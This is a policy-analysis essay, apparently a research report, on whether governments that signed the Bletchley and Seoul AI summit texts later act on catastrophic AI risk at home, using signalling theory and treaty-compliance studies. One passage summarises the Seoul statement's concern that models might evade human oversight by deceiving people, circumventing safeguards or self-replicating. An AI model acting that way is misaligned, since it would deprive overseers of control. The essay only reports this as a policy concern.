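# Whether summit endorsements of catastrophic AI risk predict governments' domestic policy

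## What governments signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and what would count as acting on it

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding international statement on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023 at a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. In it, the governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) call it the first international declaration on advanced AI safety in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. A second summit, held in Seoul six months later, produced three more texts with somewhat different groups of signatories.

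None of these texts is legally binding. Whether signing them predicted what governments would later do at home is an open question. If the governments that signed were already inclined to act on AI risk, their signatures would predict action without having caused it. A related question, for people who hope for a treaty on advanced AI, is whether a government that signed such a statement would also accept binding limits and let others verify them.

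The summit's organisers used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about biology. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories defined it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Read literally, "today's" refers to November 2023, but people use the term for whichever models are most capable at the time.

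South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly by video link. France hosted the next one in Paris in February 2025, and India followed in New Delhi in 2026. The Swiss government has announced a summit in Geneva for the first half of 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

### The Bletchley Declaration

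The declaration begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to risks in areas of daily life such as housing and employment, and then to frontier models. The governments wrote that these models' most significant capabilities carry a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", the document's only use of the word "catastrophic". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and they included problems of control, in which models do not act as people intend.

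The governments' domestic commitments fit into a single agenda item, "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". It includes more transparency from private developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public sector capability and research. Another item concerns a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The qualifications leave governments wide discretion. National approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", and on frontier risks the governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

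The declaration sets no domestic deadline or budget and does not require signatories to create any institution. It is hard to name anything short of doing nothing that would clearly breach it. A government that funds a modest research programme and publishes a policy paper has arguably kept its word. A government that decides against legislation can cite the declaration in its defence, because the signatories agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

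In the declaration, governments affirmed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They did not require developers to submit models to anyone. Some accounts make the commitments sound firmer. For example, *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the declaration calls on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

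The headline of Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) fits the chair's summary of a smaller meeting on the summit's second day better than it fits the declaration. According to that summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments recognised an "increasing role" for themselves in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, and they planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capability. Axios noted that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. Eighteen of the declaration's signatories, including China, did not take part in the meeting. The sentence about external evaluations matters because it reappeared nearly unchanged at Seoul in a text backed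 by 27 countries.

### The three Seoul texts

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents. The documents differ enough that "signing at Seoul" does not usefully describe what a government did.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Neither "catastrophic" nor "severe" appears in it; the nearest phrase is "the broad range of risks from AI". A government that signed only this text would have endorsed the idea of catastrophic risk, at most, through its reference to Bletchley. The leaders were a little more concrete about domestic action than before. They supported participants' "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), research programmes and other institutions, "including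 supervisory bodies". They also favoured governance frameworks that include risk-based approaches, but did not describe any.

Signatories endorsed "existing and ongoing" efforts to create safety institutes, so a signature may reflect a policy already in place rather than forecast a new one. Japan, for example, had launched its institute in February 2024, three months before its prime minister endorsed those efforts.

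The same eleven participants attached an annex on research cooperation, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders commended work to create publicly backed safety institutes, stated a "shared ambition" to link them in an international network, and listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building evaluations jointly. They intended to let common scientific assessments guide their policies, "where appropriate". The annex contains no statement about how bad the risks could be.

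The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is more precise about the dangers than the Bletchley text. It describes two kinds of "severe risks". A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

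They also accepted more specific tasks:

- They recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions.
- They recognised an increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that companies develop on their territory, where those models could pose severe risks.
- They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.
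- They planned to share testing methods and evaluation datasets through their safety institutes or similar bodies.

Only the item on thresholds has something like a date, so it is the easiest to check afterwards. Even on this item, the ministers promised less than the press reported. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) described an agreement to create shared thresholds, but the ministers had stated an ambition to have proposals ready for discussion. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said the countries were setting red lines, though the article said the statement "lacked specificity".

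The Seoul commitments are still easier to check than Bletchley's, because an outsider can find out whether a country has a framework for frontier risk, or whether anyone independent tests the models its companies build. However, the clause on evaluations applies only to governments with frontier developers in their territory. It commits Rwanda or Chile to almost nothing, so the absence of a national testing regime there would be weak evidence that the government signed insincerely.

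### Who signed, and who had the chance

The table groups governments by what they signed. The official Bletchley text lists "countries represented" and the British government's Seoul press release lists "signatories", but in both cases governments allowed their names to appear on a non-binding text.

| Governments | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 |
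|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No, though it took part in the meeting |
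| New Zealand | Joined on 23 October 2024 | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | Yes |

This table includes only governments that were invited. The British organisers wanted a small meeting. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, put the number of attendees at about 100, including company heads and academics as well as ministers (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). Velasco and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, write that the host has typically decided who takes part. By their account, Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to the ministers' day at Bletchley, and all of them attended and signed.

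That unanimity limits what anyone can learn from the list. Sweden and Vietnam, for example, did not sign the Bletchley Declaration because they were not invited to the summit. Comparing signatories with non-signatories therefore mostly means comparing invited with uninvited states, and this creates a selection effect because the invitations were not random. The UK government said in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it would gather a small number of countries and other participants "who have already done thinking in this area". If those countries later did more about frontier AI than others, their earlier interest might explain both the invitation and the policy.

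New Zealand is the one odd case. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated the day before the summit, lists it as a confirmed attendee, but RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) attributes its missing signature to its absence from the meeting. New Zealand signed the Ministerial Statement in May 2024 and joined the Bletchley Declaration that October. In the government's announcement, *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the minister Judith Collins began with productivity and economic development and said the declaration "affirms the potential that AI offers for society and for economies", which accurately describes its first paragraph. A government can sign a text that covers both benefits and dangers mainly for the benefits, so a signature is weaker evidence of belief in catastrophic risk than the declaration's famous sentence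 would suggest.

According to CSIS, the organisers of the Seoul summit used the same invitation list as Bletchley, although Mexico's signature shows that the two groups differed slightly. Brazil and Ireland may simply have stayed away. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists neither among the main participants in the ministers' sessions, but it also omits nine countries that adopted the statement, so it is weak evidence that Brazil and Ireland were absent.

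China was absent from the Seoul texts for two different reasons. CSIS reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it could not sign the Seoul Declaration or the Statement of Intent with the other leaders. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic account of British AI policy, nevertheless describes China as having refrained from signing the declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests that China may have been reluctant to join rules it regards as Western-centric, but calls the reason for the missing signature "not entirely clear".

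That reading fits the Ministerial Statement better. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese representatives attended the talks in person, but China did not sign. This is the clearest case in the set of a government that attended and withheld its signature. China stayed in the summit series and signed the Paris summit text the following year.

### A scale for follow-through

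Judging whether governments acted on these texts requires a definition of "follow-through" set in advance. Here it means domestic action against the risk the signatories named, which is very large and possibly irreversible harm from the most capable models. It has four steps, ordered from least to most by how much the state takes on and how much it demands of companies.

1. Public expertise and testing capacity. The government pays for people who can examine frontier models, usually in a safety institute.
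2. Voluntary arrangements with developers. Companies agree to give officials access to models, to publish safety plans or to hold back a dangerous release, and they remain free to stop.
3. Binding duties on frontier developers. The law obliges companies to assess and manage severe risks or to report incidents, with penalties for those that do not.
4. Legal power to stop a model. A public authority can forbid the training or release of a model, or order its withdrawal, whether or not the company agrees.

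The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at Seoul, belong to step 2. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks and, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". No authority can enforce that last promise, so it falls short of step 4 despite its wording.

The EU and two American states offer clear examples of step 3. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must meet some transparency requirements, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that only providers of models with "systemic risk" have substantial risk-management obligations. Those obligations apply above 10^25 computing operations, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires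 large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report, within 24 hours, any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text but allows penalties of up to three million dollars for repeat violations, while California's maximum is one million, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Fines alone do not amount to step 4, because a company that pays one can leave its model on the market. The fines are also uncertain, because it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under the Californian law, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

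California and New York did not sign anything at Bletchley. Their statutes illustrate step 3 but are not follow-through by the federal government, whose representatives did sign.

The scale measures what a state has taken on, and a higher step does not necessarily mean less danger. A well-staffed institute could do more good than an unenforced statute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, says it is too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements will affect companies' practices or actual harm. Governments can also skip steps, as the EU did when it adopted binding duties without first relying on voluntary ones of its own.

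On this scale, the specific requests in the four texts go no further than public research and testing (step 1) and transparency and evaluation in partnership with companies (step 2). The "frameworks for managing risks" in the Ministerial Statement could be laws or voluntary codes. No signatory promised to impose binding duties on developers or to create a power to stop a model. A government without a frontier law has therefore broken no promise, but its inaction is still evidence of whether a government that calls a danger potentially catastrophic goes on to treat it as one.

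Governments have passed a good deal of AI law that does not count on this scale, and the EU's AI Act contains both rules that count and rules that don't. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules, summarises the Act as banning practices such as social scoring, requiring transparency about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and setting strict obligations for AI in employment and law enforcement. These rules all apply to particular uses of AI. For example, an employer who screens applicants with software must keep a human in charge of it. That is a sensible protection against unfair rejection, but it does not require anyone to find out whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Only the Act's chapter on general-purpose models with systemic risk requires the developer to do that.

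By the same test, South Korea's framework act sets rules on use when it imposes requirements on "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, though it may also contain other kinds of rules. A law against sexual deepfakes addresses a real and present harm, but not the risk of losing control over a model.

A deepfake law honours part of the Bletchley Declaration, which covers employment, bias and deceptive content as well as catastrophic harm. But the signatories distinguished the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI from the risks of AI in daily life. If every AI law counted as follow-through, the Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm would seem to predict policy in any country that had legislated on AI for any reason.

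Reversals need to be recorded separately. A government may found an institute and later narrow its mandate, revoke an order that required developers to report, or postpone the date on which a statute applies. A record of only the furthest step the government took would hide the reversal, while a record of only its latest position would make it look as if it had never acted. Renaming an institute is not a reversal unless its tasks also change. Dropping a bill that ministers promised but never introduced is not a reversal either, because the promise alone was not follow-through.

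## Theory: when a statement that costs nothing carries information

Signing the Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of a government and bound it to very little. Economists call a message of this kind cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such a message can still carry information, because people respond to it and the sender usually cares how they respond. A listener who believes a lie will make a worse decision. If the sender shares enough of the listener's interests, that decision will hurt the sender too, so the sender tells the truth out of self-interest.

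Their example is a firm that has to give an applicant, Sally, either an easy job or a hard one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high, and overwhelmed by the hard job if it is low. She then has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. Now suppose the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability either way, so the firm would learn nothing from her claim.

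A government that signs a declaration usually falls between these two cases. It shares some aims with its audience, but it also wants them to think a little better of it than they would if they knew everything.

### A sender with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a sender can credibly convey in such in-between cases. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in one of its proofs, and the theorem stands. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, goes through the simplest version.

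The truth is a number *m*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action *y*. The receiver's payoff is −(*y* − *m*)², so the receiver wants the action to match the truth. The sender's payoff is −(*y* − *m* − *b*)², so the sender wants an action higher than the truth by *b*. Both sides know *b*, the sender's bias.

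With a bias of 0.1, precise reports can't be credible. If the receiver took them at face value, a sender who knew that the truth was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the receiver subtracted 0.1 from every report, the sender would report 0.7, and a larger discount would lead to a larger exaggeration.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the sender says only whether the truth lies below or above some cut-off *a*. On hearing "low", the receiver picks the middle of the lower interval, *a*/2. On hearing "high", the receiver picks the middle of the upper one, (1 + *a*)/2. For both messages to be honest, a sender whose truth is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between them, which means that the sender's ideal action, *a* + *b*, lies halfway between the two responses:

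*a* + *b* = *a*/2 + 1/4, and therefore *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the receiver's two possible actions are 0.15 and 0.65. Suppose the sender knows that the truth is 0.2 and wants an action of 0.3. Saying "low" produces an action 0.15 too low, while saying "high" produces one 0.35 too high. The sender therefore truthfully says "low", because exaggerating would move the action further from 0.3.

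A finer message, with three intervals, would need a bias below 1/12. At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off falls to zero, the "low" message disappears, and the sender can convey nothing. Below that limit, even one crude distinction helps the receiver considerably. With a bias of 0.1, Jiang's formula gives an average squared error of 0.031 for the receiver, 63% lower than the 0.083 when the receiver hears nothing.

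The message "low" is more informative than "high", because a sender with an upward bias has less to gain from saying "low". The receiver's best guess is 0.5 before hearing either message. Hearing "high" moves that guess by 0.15, and hearing "low" moves it by 0.35.

Talk can be informative in this model, but it doesn't have to be. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) notes that every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this prediction implausible for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

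### What bias means for a government

For a government, the hidden truth might be how much it is prepared to do about frontier AI. Its bias is then the gap between that and what it wants an audience to believe, and the gap differs by audience. A government wants to look somewhat more active than it is to voters who worry about AI. It wants to look cooperative to allies, especially if one of them is hosting the summit and wants it to succeed. The bias may run the other way with AI firms, because a government trying to attract laboratories and data centres wants them to expect less regulation than it has in mind.

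A declaration reaches voters, investors, firms and allied governments at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more or less truthful with the first. A minister tempted to exaggerate for voters may hold back because investors are reading too. But a government that would tell an ally in private how worried it is may be less frank when firms are listening. Having several audiences arguably did much less than it could have to keep the Bletchley text truthful, because its passages on catastrophic harm and on "pro-innovation" regulation gave each audience something to like.

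*Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007), a set of lecture notes by one of the model's inventors, lists two conditions that talk must meet to carry information. Different kinds of sender must want different reactions, and sender and receiver must share some interest. The first condition is harder for Bletchley to meet, because in late 2023 nearly every government probably wanted other countries to regard it as responsible about AI, whatever it planned to do at home. If so, those governments were in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job.

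Whether the second condition holds depends on the subject. Governments share a strong interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists, so they have little reason to mislead each other about whether they fear terrorists getting them. Their interests align less on restraint in building AI models, because each might gain by carrying on while the others held back. The same document could therefore be informative about governments' fear of bioterrorism but nearly meaningless about their willingness to show restraint in building models.

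A sender who always wants the same reaction can still sometimes make a credible comparison. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who only wants to make a sale and has two goods whose values to the buyer are independent. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both goods are excellent, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the risks that a government chooses to emphasise may be better evidence than its general assurance that it takes risk seriously. However, Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because it requires a seller who doesn't care at all which message to send.

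### Costly signals and audience costs

A costly signal avoids the problem of universal agreement, because a government without the stated conviction would lose too much by imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them later if they break it.

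The later penalty usually takes the form of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. Fearon modelled these costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Two leaders in a crisis decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who presses on despite this risk gives the adversary information about what he or she is willing to do.

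To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that passing a strict law on frontier models would lose a convinced government 2 units of political support and an unconvinced one 10, and that breaking a clear promise to pass it would lose either government 6. The convinced government would keep the promise, but the unconvinced one would break it, and so will make it only if promising gains more than 6 units of support. If the promise is too vague for anyone to tell when a government has broken it, the loss from breaking it drops to zero and both governments will sign.

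An audience can punish a government for breaking a commitment only if it notices the commitment, recognises the breach and cares about it. The Bletchley Declaration is so vague that almost nothing would count as a breach. A breach of the Seoul ministers' ambition on risk thresholds would be slightly easier to recognise, because that ambition had a target date.

There is also some doubt about how much audience costs matter in any setting. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes ongoing debates over whether they exist and how to test for them. Testing is hard partly because leaders who expect punishment avoid making promises they might break, so researchers rarely observe the punishment. The theory also concerns military crises, which voters follow closely. It seems unlikely that many voters would punish a minister for going back on a summit statement about model evaluations.

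Domestic action is a better candidate for a costly signal. A government's spending on staff and computing for a safety institute is a sunk cost, and a law on frontier AI ties its hands to some extent, because repealing a law takes effort and attracts attention. But spending is informative only if an unconcerned government would not have wanted to spend the money. A government might fund an institute to attract AI companies or gain standing with allies, in which case the spending would reveal little about its view of catastrophic risk.

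Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of cost to Fearon's: installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later recover in part. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Much of an institute's budget is probably best seen as an installment cost. Each year's payment is some evidence of continued interest, but a later government can stop paying.

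### Why a text that everyone signs reveals little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the problem with an undemanding text precise. Call a state treaty-willing if it would accept binding international limits on AI together with verification. Then:

P(willing | signs) = P(signs | willing) × P(willing) / P(signs)

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 60 of 200 states (30%) are treaty-willing. An easy text attracts endorsements from 95% of the willing states and 85% of the others. A demanding text attracts endorsements from 60% of the willing states and 10% of the others.

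| | Easy text | Demanding text |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty-willing states that sign | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Other states that sign | 119 of 140 | 14 of 140 |
| Treaty-willing share of signatories | 57 of 176, about 32% | 36 of 50, or 72% |
| Treaty-willing share of non-signatories | 3 of 24, or 12.5% | 24 of 150, or 16% |

An observer who sees a state sign the easy text should raise the estimated probability that the state is willing from 30% to about 32%. A signature on the demanding text raises it to 72%, even though fewer willing states sign that text. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between willing states' likelihood of signing and that of other states, which is 95 to 85, or about 1.1, for the easy text and 6 for the demanding one.

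Refusing the easy text is much more informative than signing it, because a refusal lowers the estimate from 30% to 12.5%. No invited government refused at Bletchley, so the signatures could not help an observer tell those governments apart.

The answer also depends on what the observer is trying to predict. Knowing which governments endorsed a text might let the observer tell which will fund a safety institute, but not which would let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

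### Compliance with an undemanding text

When a government signs an undemanding text, its compliance may also mean little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. She hasn't considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

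States also choose which agreements to make. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most treaties are shallow, and that states comply because they had little reason to do anything else. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cut gets deeper.

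By this standard the Bletchley Declaration had almost no depth, so perfect compliance with it would not help predict whether the same governments would keep a treaty that limited what their companies could build.

Downs and colleagues criticise scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who argue that states seldom break agreements as a calculated act. These scholars attribute most failures to ambiguous terms, a lack of capacity to comply, or changing social and economic conditions. They propose transparency, technical help and ways of settling disputes as remedies. Downs and colleagues concede that their own argument "fizzles" if regulation involves fewer conflicts between individual and collective interest than game theorists assume. They also accept that some deep arms control treaties had no enforcement provisions, although they wonder how deep those treaties were, given that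 the Soviet system whose behaviour the treaties changed soon ceased to exist.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. If governments only want to agree on how to test models, nobody gains much from breaking the agreement, and a shallow text that gets officials talking may be enough. But a state that secretly ignored a limit on training the most capable models might gain a large advantage. The reply from Chayes and Chayes seems fairly convincing for agreements on testing and much less so for limits on training.

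Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations over which states have delegated authority to a third party. Soft law relaxes one or more of these features. They argue that states often prefer soft law because it is easier to agree on, leaves room to adapt when the future is uncertain, intrudes less on sovereignty and lets governments with different interests compromise. The softness of the Bletchley text therefore isn't evidence of bad faith.

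All of these reasons applied in November 2023, when the United States and China both attended a summit on a technology whose course nobody could foresee. A government ready for a treaty could sensibly have preferred a soft text as a first step, and a government that never wanted anything more could have preferred one too, so it is hard to infer much from either one's signature.

### Sceptics and defenders of the summits

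In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defends the Bletchley summit and attacks the Paris one. He calls the draft Paris statement "a vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions" and says it makes only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims. The Paris summit itself gives the charge some support, since discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room and participants had to arrange their own sessions on companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

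Ó hÉigeartaigh, on the other hand, saw Bletchley as a serious attempt to build consensus. It set up the expert panel that wrote the safety report, gave companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and began work towards cooperation on risks that cross borders and political divides. Brookings made a similar case before the Paris summit. It described the goal as largely voluntary agreement on how to assess AI risks and test models, and argued that such a flexible process could keep pace with the technology better than the slower process used for international climate assessments.

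If the defenders are right, Bletchley could have changed policy without anyone fearing audience costs. Officials may learn from a shared scientific report, and a newly created team may press for more. This is a reasonable account of how a non-binding text could matter, but it gives less reason to think the sentence about catastrophic harm mattered, since governments could have commissioned the same report and set up the same teams without it.

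A sceptic can call the Bletchley text empty without accusing anyone of lying. Governments with very different interests all accepted it, and the simplest explanation is that it required nothing of them. If so, the argument from Downs and colleagues applies directly to the text as a pledge. But the defenders mostly value Bletchley as the start of a process, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

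Even the defenders give some reason to doubt that the consensus was a good guide to later policy. Brookings called the process "somewhat fragile" and saw the American election of November 2024 as a turning point. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that the AI safety community went to Paris expecting governments to respect the importance of what Bletchley had begun, and admits underestimating how fast political priorities were changing. These people knew who had signed what, so their surprise is one piece of evidence that the signatures did not make later policy easy to predict.

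Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. Britain said it declined to sign the Paris statement because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, observers widely speculated that the United States declined partly because of language on diversity and inclusion. Recording only that neither country signed would hide the difference between these objections.

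### Four readings of the Bletchley signatures

The theory leaves four plausible readings of what happened at Bletchley. The signatures may have been empty talk, with governments signing because it required nothing of them and refusing would have been awkward. There may have been a selection effect, in which the governments that signed were already inclined to act, or a commitment effect, in which signing changed what they did. Finally, signing may have created a commitment that lasts only as long as the government that made it, because only the ministers who signed feel bound by it.

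Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, draws a related distinction between institutions that create commitments and institutions that serve as costly signals. A commitment changes what a state does later, while a signal reveals something about the state that was already true. The four readings predict different things:

| Reading | Signatories compared with similar non-signatories | Timing of domestic action | After a change of government |
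|---|---|---|---|
| Empty talk | No more follow-through | Unrelated to the summit | No particular pattern |
| Selection effect | More follow-through, but little or no gap once earlier policy is taken into account | Often planned or under way before signing | Depends on the new leaders' own views |
| Commitment effect | More follow-through, even among states with the same earlier policy | Begins after signing, on matters the text covers | Continues, even under less sympathetic leaders |
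| Commitment of one government | More follow-through at first | Begins after signing | Weakens or reverses |

A selection effect would help a forecaster, who only needs signing to correlate with later action, but it would disappoint a summit organiser who hoped to change policy. At Bletchley, any selection must have happened through the invitations, so a forecaster who already had the guest list would have learned nothing more from the signatures.

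Telling selection from commitment is hard because governments often save announcements for summits. A policy a minister announces a week after signing may have been in preparation for a year. More convincing evidence of commitment would be a step the government had opposed or never considered, along with records showing that officials used the declaration to argue for it. AI has also advanced greatly since 2023, which gave every government new reasons to act whether or not it had signed. Comparing signatories with non-signatories helps account for this, but only if the non-signatories resemble the states Britain chose to invite.

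A new government that dismantles its predecessor's AI policy is evidence against a lasting commitment effect. It doesn't show that the previous government had felt bound by its signature, because a selection effect predicts the same reversal when leaders who cared about frontier risk lose office to leaders who don't. A reversal without a change of government is stronger evidence against commitment, because it counts against both a lasting effect and one that binds only the government that signed. The best evidence for a lasting commitment effect would be a sceptical successor who kept the policy and cited the declaration as a reason.

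None of these readings, including a lasting commitment effect, implies that a government is willing to join a treaty. The declaration contains no limits on AI development and no verification, so a government could feel fully bound by it and pass a strict frontier AI law at home while refusing to let other countries check its compliance.

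## What studies of other international pledges found

Political scientists have tested for more than two decades whether governments that sign international commitments later behave differently from those that don't. Most of their data come from binding treaties, which ought to be harder to sign insincerely than a summit declaration. If signing a treaty predicts little about what a government does later, signing the Bletchley declaration should probably predict even less.

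### Human rights treaties

Governments rarely punish each other for breaking human rights treaties, because one state's abuse of its own citizens seldom harms other states. This makes these treaties the binding agreements most similar to a summit declaration.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament for 166 nations over nearly forty years. States that had ratified the worldwide treaties had better average records than other states, but some of the gaps were tiny. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant), parties to the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and other states 2.76.

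The convention has an optional clause, Article 21, under which a state lets other parties file complaints against it. Among countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, Hathaway reports these ratification rates:

| Torture rating | Ratified the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (rampant) | 51% | 2% |

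An observer could infer almost nothing about whether one of these countries tortured people from its ratification of the convention, but a great deal from its acceptance of the complaints clause. The exact percentages warrant some caution because the figures pool many years and the worst category probably contains few democracies. Still, the pattern fits the contrast between an easy text and a demanding one.

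Hathaway then tested whether ratifying states did better than expected after controlling for war, population, wealth, democracy and the previous year's record, among other factors. Across the whole sample, ratification was not associated with significantly better practice for any worldwide treaty. For the genocide and torture conventions, it was associated with significantly worse practice in some versions of the analysis. Accepting Article 21 made no significant difference either, which suggests that whether states accepted it mostly reflected how they already behaved. The main exception was full democracies, where Hathaway found some evidence that ratification was associated with better practice.

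Hathaway suggests that ratification might go with worse practice because governments win approval for the position they take, and monitoring is too weak for anyone to take the approval back. Ratifying can then relieve pressure for real change. Hathaway also concedes that states with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, or that outsiders may learn more about abuses in states that have ratified. The statistics can't rule out either possibility, so they are much better evidence that ratification is a poor predictor than that it does harm.

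*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) compared how many of six core human rights treaties 153 states had ratified with their levels of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment from 1976 to 1999, rated on a five-step scale. In its model, an otherwise average autocracy has a 28% chance of "widespread repression", the middle step, with no treaties ratified and a 42% chance with all six. For a democracy, the chance rises from 18% to 30%. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better records, which Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui attribute to campaigners using the treaties to press for change.

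When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the estimated effect of treaty ratification fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Ratifications and recorded repression both rose over the period, so some of the original association may come from a shared trend. To check whether ratification had merely attracted more scrutiny, they compared American government reports on 15 randomly chosen states before and after those states ratified the torture convention, and found no consistent increase in coverage.

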